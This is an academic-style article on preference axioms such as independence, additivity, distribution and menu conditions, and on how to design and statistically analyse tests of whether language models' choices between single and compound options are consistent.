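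A more intuitive repair is to apply independence to bundles that contain the same item more than once. Caradonna and Chambers use an extension of this kind to test whether a ranking is additive. In Maclagan's example it produces a cycle, where each step exchanges part of a bundle for something the agent likes less:

1. Start with a mug, a scarf and a radio.
2. Exchange the scarf and radio for a pen, a mug and a lamp. This leaves a pen, two mugs and a lamp.
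3. Exchange a mug and the lamp for a pen and a radio. This leaves two pens, a mug and a radio.
4. Exchange a pen and the mug for a lamp. This leaves a pen, a lamp and a radio.
5. Exchange the pen and lamp for a mug and a scarf. This leaves a mug, a scarf and a radio, the original bundle.

The original ranking avoids the cycle only because it does not cover bundles with two pens or two mugs.

Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, ranks differences instead. Preferring a pen and a mug to a lamp amounts to judging that the pen is worth more than the difference between the lamp and the mug. Read in this way, the four preferences imply that:

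- the pen is worth more than the difference between the lamp and the mug
- that difference is greater than the difference between the scarf and the pen
- that difference is greater than the difference between the mug and lamp together and the radio
- that difference is greater than the worth of the pen

Snow first assumes that such comparisons of differences are transitive, which rules out this circle. He adds a second assumption about collections of options, and the two together yield necessary and sufficient conditions for additivity in his setting.

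De Finetti had earlier enlarged the set of events with many equally likely ones, such as the results of imaginary coin tosses. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that a finite version of this method works. Snow objects that the coins bring in the objective probabilities de Finetti wanted to avoid. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for existence of a unique measure strictly agreeing* lists several other conditions, including Savage's and Luce's, that are sufficient but not necessary for an additive measure.

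It is debatable whether breaking a cancellation condition is irrational. Snow imagines someone who makes several choices, each between two $1 bets. If the bets follow the pattern above, the bets the person takes will pay the same total as the bets they turn down, yet the person judges the first set to be better. Snow considers this a milder problem than a guaranteed loss and thinks it violates no rule of rational belief. The case for calling it irrational is even weaker for goods, because a second mug may be worth less than the first.

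### When a violation is reasonable

Independence and additivity both fail when the value of one component depends on another. The values below illustrate four common cases.

| Relation between the components | Example | Worth separately | Worth together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complements | a torch and its batteries | 1 and 1 | 8 |
| Substitutes | an umbrella and a raincoat | 6 and 5 | 7 |
| Diminishing value | a loaf of bread and another loaf | 5 and 5 | 7 |
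| Incompatible components | tickets to concerts in Paris and Rome on the same night | 9 and 8 | 9 |

Suppose a carton of milk is worth 3 to a shopper, whether or not they have bread. With no bread, the shopper prefers a loaf, worth 5, to the milk. If a loaf is added to both options, the shopper prefers a loaf with milk, worth 8, to two loaves, worth 7. This reversal violates independence, but it is reasonable because the second loaf adds only 2.

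Similarly, someone who prefers the Rome ticket to a book worth 3 should prefer the book if they already have the Paris ticket, because they can't attend both concerts and the second ticket adds nothing.

The interaction between two components can be written as the value of the pair minus the values of its parts:

I(a, c) = u(a∧c) − u(a) − u(c)

Adding c to both a and b then changes the difference between them as follows:

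u(a∧c) − u(b∧c) = [u(a) − u(b)] + [I(a, c) − I(b, c)]

Additivity fails on this scale whenever an interaction is not zero, but independence can still hold. If c interacts equally with a and b, the last bracket is zero and the preference is unchanged. If the interactions are unequal, the preference reverses only when the difference between them outweighs the original difference between a and b. Reversals should therefore be most common between options that the agent likes almost equally.

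Diminishing value does not always rule out an additive representation. If options consist only of money, and the agent values each extra dollar less than the one before, u is not additive. But the agent still ranks the options by their total dollars, and those totals are additive. An additive representation exists if any scale that preserves the agent's ranking makes the values add up, even if the first scale an observer tries does not.

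Sandomirskiy and colleagues derive an additive scale for combined outcomes that the agent treats as separable. The derivation starts from a ranking of outcomes rather than numerical values, and the scale is unique except for the choice of unit. The result doesn't apply to items that interact, such as a torch and its batteries.

Under von Wright's amplification, someone prefers a torch to a candle if and only if she prefers it whatever else is true. Someone who prefers the torch only when there are batteries therefore does not prefer a torch to a candle in his sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the holistic property of preference. So a shopper whose preference for bread over milk depends on what is already in the kitchen hasn't contradicted herself, because she has no preference between the two that holds in all circumstances.

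These exceptions do not excuse every violation. It is hard to think of a reason why the guest would prefer coffee to tea, but tea to coffee when either comes with the same newspaper. Anyone who defends a violation should be able to describe the interaction and explain why it favours the option that gained.

### Distribution

The distribution postulate breaks a compound option apart. Halldén proposed it as one of fourteen optional additions to his Theory A:

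p ≻ (q∧r) → (p ≻ q) ∧ (p ≻ r)

Under distribution, an agent that prefers p to q and r together must also prefer p to each of them separately. This fails for sums of money. Let p be gaining $50, q losing $100 and r gaining $80. Together, q and r amount to losing $20, so anyone who wants more money prefers p to the combination. Distribution would then require that person to prefer gaining $50 to gaining $80.

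This failure occurs even though the amounts add up exactly and the agent's preferences satisfy independence and composition. It occurs because a loss can make a combination unattractive even when the other component is very good. Distribution holds when neither component makes the other worse, because q and r together are then at least as good as either alone, and anything better than both together is better than each. Not every violation of distribution should count against a language model, since a violation may be the correct answer when the components include something bad.

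In Theory A, adding this postulate also has consequences for options joined by "or". Suppose the agent prefers "s or t" to v. By contraposition, it prefers not-v to "neither s nor t". Distribution splits the second option, so the agent prefers not-v to not-s and to not-t. Two more uses of contraposition give:

(s∨t) ≻ v → (s ≻ v) ∧ (t ≻ v)

Von Wright accepted a stronger principle of the same kind, called disjunctive distribution. Under this principle, an agent prefers "p or q" to "r or s" exactly when it prefers each of p and q to each of r and s. Every comparison excludes the states on the other side, and both options are compared in isolation from their alternatives.

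Bengt Hansson (1968), in *Fundamental axioms for preference relations*, proved some consequences of several axioms of this type. He argued that these consequences were too peculiar to fit the intended meaning of preference, and concluded that preference distributes over "or" only in very restricted contexts, if ever.

The formula above has a strange consequence. "A holiday" is logically equivalent to "a holiday with food poisoning, or a holiday without it", so someone who prefers a holiday to staying at home would have to prefer a holiday with food poisoning to staying at home. The same applies to any other misfortune that can happen on holiday.

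The formula also conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, in which the value of "s or t" is an average of their values when the two exclude each other. Suppose someone will get either a car worth 100 or a pen worth 1, with equal probability. The average is 50.5, so "car or pen" is better than a mug worth 3, even though the pen alone is worse than the mug. The formula holds under von Wright's strictest definition of preference if v can't be true together with s or with t. That definition requires every world with only the first option to be better than every world with only the second. Few ordinary preferences meet that standard, because almost any preferred option, such as a holiday, could go wrong.

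### Expansion of the menu

Expansion in the theory of choice concerns adding options to a menu, which has a different effect from adding components to an option. Someone offered a menu of coffee and tea gets one of them, while someone who chooses a bundle of coffee and tea gets both. Adding a chore to a menu therefore does no harm, because the chooser can ignore it, but anyone who chooses a bundle has to do the chores in it.

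Amartya Sen's conditions compare choices from different menus. In the formulas below, C(X) is the set of options an agent would be willing to choose from menu X.

| Condition | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contraction (α) | if x is in C(Y), and X is a smaller menu within Y that contains x, then x is in C(X) | The best film of ten is still the best of any five that include it |
| Expansion (β) | if x and y are both in C(X), and Y contains X, then x is in C(Y) exactly when y is | If two films tie for best of five, then both or neither are best of ten |
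| Expansion (γ) | if x is in C(X) and in C(Y), then x is in C(X∪Y) | A film that is best on each of two lists is best on the combined list |

As Lehmann notes, γ does not follow from contraction. None of these conditions involves joining two options into one, so an agent could satisfy all three and still violate independence or composition.

Upadhyay (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, tested contraction and β on four small open models that recommended films: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The scenarios came from MovieLens-100K, a collection of film ratings. The models violated contraction in 37–65% of cases, β in 4–6% and transitivity in 5–13%. They also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30–59% of cases. This is a condition on menus, which requires that a preference between two options not depend on what else is available.

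Upadhyay concludes that the models are much more consistent in pairwise choices than in choices from larger sets. The difference in consistency may be smaller than the difference in violation rates, because some conditions are easier to violate by chance. An agent that makes three pairwise choices at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. If the same agent chooses one film from a long list and then one from a shorter list of five that includes the first choice, it violates contraction 80% of the time. β applies only when two options tie, so its low violation rate would be weak evidence of consistency if ties were rare.

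The order in which options are listed could also explain some of the failures. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offered models menus of investment portfolios and found that their choices largely satisfied its measures of the axioms of utility theory. But they did not satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and many models had a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. Among the models with severe bias, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B had the largest violations when the menu grew. Adding or removing an option can move the others to new positions, so a model with this bias may change its choice even if its ranking of the options stays the same.

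## How is such a consistency test run on a language model?

To test a model on compound options, a tester has to offer it both the compound options and their parts, many times each, and compare the answers. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of conjunctive expansibility on a language model, but the tools for one exist because researchers have often tested pairwise choices between single options.

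Many of these studies build on *Utility Engineering*, in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety tested 23 models. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed each model two outcomes at a time. They asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and forced a choice by telling it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, sampling each answer with the probability the model gave it. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

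The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. They fitted ratings to the answers, added pairs of outcomes that had similar ratings and few comparisons so far, and fitted the ratings again.

Their ratings come from a Thurstonian model. It treats the value of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model picks x over y whenever the draw for x is higher, which happens with probability:

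P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time.

Other researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single rating θ and makes the choice depend on the difference:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(x) − θ(y)))

A difference of 1 means that the model picks x 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

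In *Utility Engineering*, the ratings fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, far fewer than random answers would produce. Larger models also came closer to rating a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' ratings. This held even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the rating of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" roughly matched the weighted average of the ratings for the individual candidates, as Jeffrey's theory would require.

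None of these tests combines outcomes with "and". *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests four axioms of expected utility theory on language models, but it also uses lotteries. The low rate of cycles may also be partly due to the list of outcomes, which includes both a gift of $10 and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. It is easy to choose consistently between such unequal outcomes. Still, the link between capability and consistency also appears with other options and newer models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between realistic questions and work tasks, and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones.

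### Choosing the components

The components should not interact, because an interaction can make a mismatch reasonable. One way to arrange this is to take competing options from the same setting and combine them only with options from an unrelated one. Suppose a tester uses four events:

- a town in Canada opens a library
- the same town opens a swimming pool
- a museum in Peru restores a painting
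- the same museum restores a clock

Each compound option pairs one event in Canada with one in Peru. A library in Canada is unlikely to change the value of a restored painting in Peru. It might make a pool in the same town more or less useful, but no option includes both a library and a pool.

Gifts to the model make poor components because nobody knows what a language model would do with a kayak, or whether also having a horse would make the kayak more or less valuable to it. Larger amounts of the same good are also unsuitable, because a test that combined them would mostly measure diminishing value. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings for amounts of wellbeing closely followed a logarithmic curve, on which going from 10 units to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40.

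The tester can ask several people to look for combinations that are impossible or that depend on each other, and remove them. This has to happen before the model makes any compound choices. If the tester removes combinations because the model's answers to them look strange, the remaining answers will look consistent even if the model is not.

The selection procedure in *Utility Engineering* also needs changing. It selects pairs that improve the ratings, but a consistency test needs specific sets of related pairs. If the tester asks the model to choose between "the library and the painting" and "the pool and the clock", the tester must also ask it to choose between the library and the pool, and between the painting and the clock.

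### Writing the prompts

All the prompts can begin with the same two sentences: "Only the events listed in the option you choose will happen. Which option do you prefer?" The options could then be:

| Name of prompt | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Town | The town opens a library | The town opens a pool |
| Museum | The museum restores a painting | The museum restores a clock |
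| Expanded | The town opens a library and does not open a pool | The town opens a pool and does not open a library |
| Same painting | The town opens a library and the museum restores a painting | The town opens a pool and the museum restores a painting |
| Same pool | The town opens a pool and the museum restores a painting | The town opens a pool and the museum restores a clock |
| Both differ | The town opens a library and the museum restores a painting | The town opens a pool and the museum restores a clock |

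Suppose the model picks the library in the Town prompt and the painting in the Museum prompt. The axioms then make these predictions:

- Under conjunctive expansibility, it picks the library without the pool in the Expanded prompt.
- Under independence, it picks the library again in the Same painting prompt, and the painting again in the Same pool prompt.
- Under composition, it picks the library and the painting in the Both differ prompt.

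The opening sentence about what will happen matters for expansibility because it rules out the inclusive reading, under which a mismatch may be reasonable. *Utility Engineering* encourages the inclusive reading by describing the options as observations from which the model has to infer a state of the world.

The Town prompt is therefore worth running both with and without the opening sentence. If adding the sentence changes the answers, the model probably read the original question inclusively. If the answers change only in the Expanded prompt, the word "not" may be the cause.

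Models can be sensitive to how a sentence expresses a negation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), 29 models answered matched questions correctly 52.3% of the time when the negation was part of a word, as in "incorrect", and 33.6% of the time when it was separate, as in "not correct". The paper attributes this gap to the fact that "Is it not correct that ...?" can sound like a request for agreement. That ambiguity doesn't arise when "not" appears in a description of an option, so the effect on the Expanded prompt could be much smaller. But researchers can easily add a second version in which the town "remains without a pool", and ask the model afterwards whether the town has a pool under each option.

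The tester can also negate the question and ask which option the model would rather avoid. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made a similar change when models compared summaries, documents and the order of events. Ten models, all now old, correctly reversed their answers in 39% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Negating the question is a useful check on whether a model understands it, but it doesn't test contraposition or conjunctive expansibility, which negate the options.

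### Collecting the answers

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, describe a careful way to collect answers. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four lists of 50 items. For every pair of items, they:

1. wrote four versions of the instructions, with two phrasings of the question and with or without a role such as "professional comedian"
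2. showed the items in both orders under each version
3. labelled the items with randomly chosen letters
4. sampled several answers to each resulting prompt
5. discarded any answer that did not contain one of the two letters

Varying the instructions guards against a result that depends on a single phrasing. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by changing the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels of their prompts, and GPT-4o's ratings under the different versions correlated strongly. But ratings can correlate strongly across a long list even when many pairs of options with similar ratings switch order. An interaction could also most easily reverse a preference between such options. Researchers testing compound options should therefore report how often individual choices changed with the phrasing.

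#### Refusals

Discarding answers is harmless if they are few and random. But suppose a model gives 12 usable answers out of 20 to the Expanded prompt, and 9 of them favour the library. The library gets 75% of the usable answers, but it would get only 45% of all 20 if the other 8 had gone to the pool. The tester should report the number of discarded answers for each prompt, since a compound option can lead to more refusals than either of its parts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses a completeness index for a related purpose, which measures how likely a model is to answer with one of the options offered.

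#### Reasoning before answering

The tester should also use the same reasoning settings for single and compound options. Liu and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step often made their choices less transitive. When Deepseek-chat-v2 compared summaries, the share of five-item sets without a cycle fell from 93% to 79%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models applied different standards in different comparisons. Today's reasoning models may behave differently, but a mismatch will be hard to interpret if a model reasons at length only about the compound options.

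#### Position bias

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, offered models pairs of answers to exam questions in both orders. GPT-4o picked the same answer both times for 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for random choices. This result overstates how inconsistent the model is on pairs with a clear winner. If a question has four possible answers and only one is right, half of the six pairs consist of two wrong answers, and a model may have no reason to prefer either.

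Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models use position to express indifference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option came first. It picked the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Their ratings also predicted choices better when they averaged over the two orders, which counts always picking the first option as a tie.

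This evidence also fits a simpler account, in which a model has a weak preference and a constant pull toward one position. Whenever the pull is stronger than the preference, the model will choose the same position in both orders. Wang and colleagues allow for such a pull by adding a term α to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x ≻ y, with x first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(x) − θ(y) + α))

When x comes second, α is subtracted instead. If x has a rating 1 higher than y and α is 3, the model picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when x comes second. The average is 55%, but without the bias the model would pick x 73% of the time. Averaging over both orders keeps the direction of the preference but understates its strength. If longer prompts increase position bias, a model's preferences between compound options will look weaker than its preferences between single ones, even if nothing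 else has changed.

A simple check is to offer the same event as both options. A model without position bias should choose each position half the time.

#### Making the choice real

Mazeika and colleagues describe their data mainly as stated preferences, because they ask a model which outcome it prefers and the answer has no consequences. Wang and colleagues made models perform the tasks they chose. To save money, they stopped the longest tasks after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models couldn't have known this when they chose. The same approach works for compound options made of tasks, since a model that picks two tasks can be made to do both, but not for outcomes a model can't bring about, such as libraries in Canada.

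### When is a difference a violation?

Suppose the tester gets 20 answers to the Town prompt and 20 to the Expanded prompt, ten in each order.

| Prompt | Times the model picks the library | Share | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Expanded | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |

To test whether the two shares differ, the tester first pools them. The model picked the library in 25 of 40 trials, or 62.5%. If that were the true share for both prompts, the difference divided by its standard error would be:

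z = (0.80 − 0.45) / √(0.625 × 0.375 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 2.3

A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which is safer for small samples, gives just under 5%. So there is some evidence that the longer wording changed the model's choices.

But conjunctive expansibility concerns the direction of a preference, and the tester has not shown that the direction reversed. A chooser with no preference would pick the library 9 times or fewer in 41% of such experiments. The model may still prefer the library in the Expanded prompt, only less strongly. The tester could conclude at the 5% level that the model prefers the pool only if it picked the library at most 5 times out of 20. If the model's true rate of choosing the library is 45%, the tester would need about 780 trials for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate is below half.

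A true share of exactly 50% in the Expanded prompt would also break the principle, because the model would have gone from a preference to a tie. No experiment can show that a share is exactly 50%, though, and several kinds of error push shares in that direction. Position bias does so when the tester averages over both orders. So do random answers. Chawla and colleagues allow for these by assuming that the model tosses a fair coin in a fraction α of cases, where α now measures randomness and not position bias:

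P(x ≻ y) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(θ(x) − θ(y)))

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also allows for such lapses when it models economic choices. With more lapses, a preference of 80% can shrink to 60% or 51%, but it can't fall below 50%. A share clearly below half is therefore much better evidence of a violation than a share close to half.

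These calculations assume that the 20 answers are independent draws. If a model always answers "A", the tester gets exactly 10 choices of the library in every set of 20, and the usual formulas overstate the uncertainty. If the model is set to always give its most likely answer, 20 repetitions of a prompt provide no more information than one. Even when the answers vary, 20 answers to a single phrasing reveal little about other phrasings. It is better to spread the trials over several versions of each prompt and check whether the difference appears in most of them.

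#### Many pairs

A tester who runs 100 such comparisons at the 5% level should expect about five significant differences even if the two prompts in every pair have the same true shares. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 100 comparisons, that means a p-value below 0.0005, or a z of about 3.5. The difference in the example has a p-value of 0.022, so it would remain significant after a correction for two comparisons but not for three.

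*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applies a correction of this kind when it tests whether models produce better work if an outcome they rank highly is at stake. The corrected lower bound was not above 50% in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

A different approach is to count reversals over all pairs and compare the total with the number expected from noise alone. The tester can estimate the effect of noise by running the Town prompt twice. If a model chooses the library 60% of the time on average, two runs of 20 trials will have opposite majorities about 19% of the time. A study that reports reversals in 19% of close pairs without this comparison has not shown inconsistency.

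### What ratings can show

A tester cannot use Bradley–Terry ratings alone to check whether the rating of the library and the painting together equals the sum of their separate ratings. The predicted choices depend only on differences between ratings, so adding the same number to every rating, single or compound, changes no prediction.

| | Library | Painting | Sum of the two | Library and painting |
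| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ratings | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same ratings plus 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Both rows describe the same choices, but the values appear to be additive only in the first. Software has to set the zero by some rule. Chawla and colleagues, for example, make the ratings sum to zero, so the zero moves when someone adds an unpopular item to the list.

Adding ratings together requires a zero point, the rating at which an option is neither good nor bad. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, claim to have found one that separates good experiences from bad ones for language models. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence for something like good and bad feelings in language models, describes the central method of *AI Wellbeing* as building on that of Mazeika and colleagues.

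Another possibility is to include "nothing changes" among the options and treat its rating as zero. The test of additivity is then:

θ(library and painting) + θ(nothing changes) = θ(library) + θ(painting)

Each side now has two ratings, so adding the same number to every rating does not change the comparison. But the result depends on whether the model interprets "nothing changes" literally. It may rate a town without a new library as if the town were in decline.

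Comparing differences avoids the problem. The tester can check whether the library beats the pool by the same amount with and without the painting:

θ(library and painting) − θ(pool and painting) = θ(library) − θ(pool)

This requires the same scale on both sides, though not a zero point, and the scale depends on noise. If a model picks the better of two options 88% of the time, their ratings differ by 2. If a longer prompt makes its answers noisier, so that it picks the better option only 73% of the time, the difference falls to 1. The fitted preference is half as strong, even if the model values the events just as before.

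| Claim about the ratings | Needs a zero point | Needs equal noise for single and compound options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The preference keeps its direction | No | No |
| The preference keeps its strength | No | Yes |
| The value of the pair is the sum of the values of its parts | Yes | Yes |

The unit is also a convention. Wang and colleagues multiply their ratings by 400/ln(10), or about 174, to get the Elo scale used in chess. A difference of 600 on that scale means only that the higher-rated option has a 97% chance of being chosen over the other.

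The tester must also include some choices between single and compound options, such as the clock alone against the library and the painting together. Without these choices, the tester can't tell how the ratings of single options line up with the ratings of compound options, because each set has its own arbitrary zero.

The fitting method can also cause differences. Wang and colleagues use regularisation, a penalty that pulls ratings toward zero to keep them from becoming extreme. The penalty has more effect on options with fewer comparisons. If the tester asks about compound options less often than single ones, the penalty alone may bring the compound options' ratings closer together.

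Shared components are also a problem, because the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* draws each option's value independently. Suppose that values are additive, each single event has a variance of 1, and the library's mean value is 1 higher than the pool's. The language model then picks the library over the pool 76% of the time. Adding the painting to both options leaves this share at 76%, because the painting's value cancels. But a Thurstonian model that treats the two compound options as independent counts the painting's variance twice and predicts 69%. A perfectly consistent language model would therefore seem to prefer the library more strongly than its ratings predict.

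### Several orderings instead of one

Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models assume that a language model has one ranking and applies it with some noise. Chawla and colleagues argue that a single ranking often can't explain the choices. They asked their seven language models to compare jokes, the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people in Moral Machine dilemmas, where a runaway car must hit one of two pedestrians.

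Chawla and colleagues test for a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y and y over z, each at least half the time, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. They measured how far the models fell short of this and compared the result with 1,000 simulated datasets in which all choices followed a single ranking, apart from noise. In nearly all cases, the models fell further short than chance would explain, including when the wording and order of the prompt were fixed.

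This is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but a Thurstonian model with unequal variances can break the condition while still ranking the options in a single order. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and x has a standard deviation of 4 while the others have 0.5. Then x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 92% of the time, but x beats z only 69% of the time. *Utility Engineering* uses a model that allows unequal variances like these. Such a model still can't produce a cycle in which each option beats the next more than half the time, and Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

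Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each choice, one ranking is drawn at random, some more often than others, and the Bradley–Terry formula is applied to it with occasional coin tosses. To check that the extra rankings were not fitting noise, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the model's choices on those pairs. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and Moral Machine dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

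The number of rankings needed for the Moral Machine dilemmas varied widely, from only one for Gemma 4 31B to the equivalent of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 figure is less certain, because the method worked well on artificial data with up to four rankings but less well with five. A ranking also need not represent a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about the facts. They also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated between comparisons.

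If a model switches between rankings, its choices can violate composition even when every ranking satisfies it. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often, each with additive values. The table shows how much better the first option is under each ranking.

| Ranking | Library against pool | Painting against clock | Library and painting against pool and clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | +1 | −3 | −2 |
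| Second | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Third | +1 | +1 | +2 |

In separate choices, the model picks the library and the painting two-thirds of the time each. But when the options are paired, it picks the pool and the clock together over the library and the painting together, also two-thirds of the time.

Independence can't fail in this way. Every ranking that puts the library above the pool also puts the library and the painting above the pool and the painting, so the model picks the library two-thirds of the time in both cases. Nor can conjunctive expansibility fail in this way when each option excludes the other. In this example, the model would satisfy independence in the Same painting and Same pool prompts and fail only in the Both differ prompt. That pattern points to a mixture. A reversal in the Same painting prompt needs another explanation, which could be an interaction, a misreading, or that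 mentioning a painting makes the model use a different ranking more often.

A tester can investigate this by putting all six choices into a single prompt. If the model keeps to one ranking within a response, each response should satisfy composition even though the totals over many responses do not. But the earlier answers are then in the model's context and may make the later ones more consistent with them, so the tester would also need to collect answers from separate prompts.

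## Does a model value two tasks or experiences together as it values them singly?

The experiment mentioned earlier, which asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two tasks they wanted to do, also included options made up of two tasks in sequence. This tested additivity, which means that the rating of a sequence equals the sum of the two tasks' separate ratings. It did not test conjunctive expansibility, because the options only list tasks to do and never rule out the tasks in the other option.

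### Two tasks in a row

Ten of the twelve tasks came from Anthropic, which had earlier asked Claude Opus 4 to choose between tasks and published the model's five most and five least preferred. The five favourites were a monologue, a poem, an art installation, an imaginary deep-sea creature and a guide to building a cheap water filter. The five least preferred were requests for help with serious harm. The last two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like".

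When each option was a single task, the researcher asked the model whether it wanted to do one task or another. When each option had two tasks, the researcher asked whether it wanted to do one task followed by a second, or a third followed by a fourth. The researcher used five wordings for each comparison. The models only had to choose, not carry out the tasks.

The researcher then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the choices and set the rating of "Do nothing" to zero. A positive rating therefore means that, according to the fit, the model would choose the task over "Do nothing" more than half the time.

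The ratings of sequences correlated with the sums of the single ratings, though far from perfectly. This is weaker evidence of additivity than it may seem, because most of the tasks come from the two ends of Opus 4's ranking. Suppose a model rates each of the five favourites at 1 and each of the five harmful tasks at −6, and rates a sequence by its worse task alone. This model adds nothing up. The ten tasks form 45 pairs:

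| Pair | Number of pairs | Sum of the single ratings | Rating of the sequence | Best straight-line prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two favourites | 10 | 2 | 1 | −0.9 |
| One favourite, one harmful task | 25 | −5 | −6 | −4.4 |
| Two harmful tasks | 10 | −12 | −6 | −7.9 |

The correlation between the sums and the ratings is still 0.80. With these tasks, almost any rule that ranks harmless sequences above harmful ones will produce a high correlation. A set of tasks with similar ratings would be a much harder test.

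GPT-5 mini's ratings depart from a straight line in a similar way at the lower end. The model rates sequences of its most disliked tasks higher than the line predicts, and sequences of tasks closer to neutral lower than the line predicts. A model that refuses any request with a harmful part would be expected to show the first result, since a second harmful part would make little difference.

But the result could also come from forcing the model to choose. If it would rather refuse both sequences, it may pick between them almost at random, which would make their ratings similar. The two explanations predict different choices when only one task in each sequence is harmful. A model that judges a sequence only by its worst task should be indifferent between "a poem, then a harmful task" and "a water filter, then the same harmful task", even if it strongly prefers the poem to the filter. That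 indifference would violate independence. If the model still picks the sequence with the poem, its inability to rank sequences is probably limited to those with no acceptable task.

#### Doing nothing

In Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings, "do nothing" scores lower than many single tasks but higher than sequences of those same tasks.

Suppose the poem is rated 2 and the sea creature 1. If ratings add up, the two in a row should be rated 3, but in Haiku's pattern they would be rated below zero. This pattern violates composition as well as additivity. If the poem and the creature each beat doing nothing, the two together should beat doing nothing twice, which amounts to doing nothing. This is a more serious departure than GPT-5 mini's curve because the preference changes direction, not only strength.

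A person could have good reason for these preferences, since someone may be glad to write one poem but would rather rest than then design a sea creature. The workers who decoded strings of letters for Fallucchi and Kaufmann also wanted extra pay for the second batch. A language model doesn't tire between two short tasks, but it may have learned to choose as people do, or it may treat a longer request as worse whatever it contains.

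The rest of Haiku's results would fit a fixed penalty for having a second task. Suppose every sequence of two real tasks loses 4 points. The ratings of these sequences still rise in step with the sums, and adding the same task to two others never changes which one Haiku prefers. A sequence with "Do nothing" loses no points because it has no second task. Haiku could therefore violate independence only when one option includes "Do nothing" and the other has two real tasks.

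Ratings summarise many choices, though, so they can't show which individual choices reversed. A follow-up could give Haiku four choices: the poem or nothing, the creature or nothing, both or nothing, and both or the poem alone. If longer options carry a fixed penalty, Haiku would also choose the poem alone over both whenever the creature is worth less than the penalty.

A perfect correlation would not prove additivity, because the correlation would also be 1 if every sequence were worth exactly half the sum of its parts. The slope of the line would be lower in that case, but noisier choices between sequences would also lower it. The direction of Haiku's result is easier to interpret because random noise alone can't reverse a preference.

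### Ratings that depend on how the model answers

For single tasks, the researcher collected answers in two formats. In the free-form version, the model could write up to 1,000 tokens, and a second language model, GPT-4.1 nano, identified which option, if any, the first model had chosen. In the structured version, the model had to return one of the two options as data and could not decline. To save resources, the researcher tested sequences only in the structured version.

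Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models. But the ratings differed substantially in size, and for some tasks the confidence intervals for the two formats did not overlap. The researcher suggests that writing freely may give a model more opportunity to reason before it chooses.

The rating format can affect whether the ratings add up. Suppose a model rates two tasks 2 and 1 in the structured format and 3 and 1.5 in the free-form one, and rates the sequence of both tasks 3 in the structured format. The sequence's rating then equals the sum of the structured ratings but is a third below the sum of the free-form ratings, 4.5. A fair test has to use the same format for the single tasks and the sequence, and the result for one format may not hold for the other.

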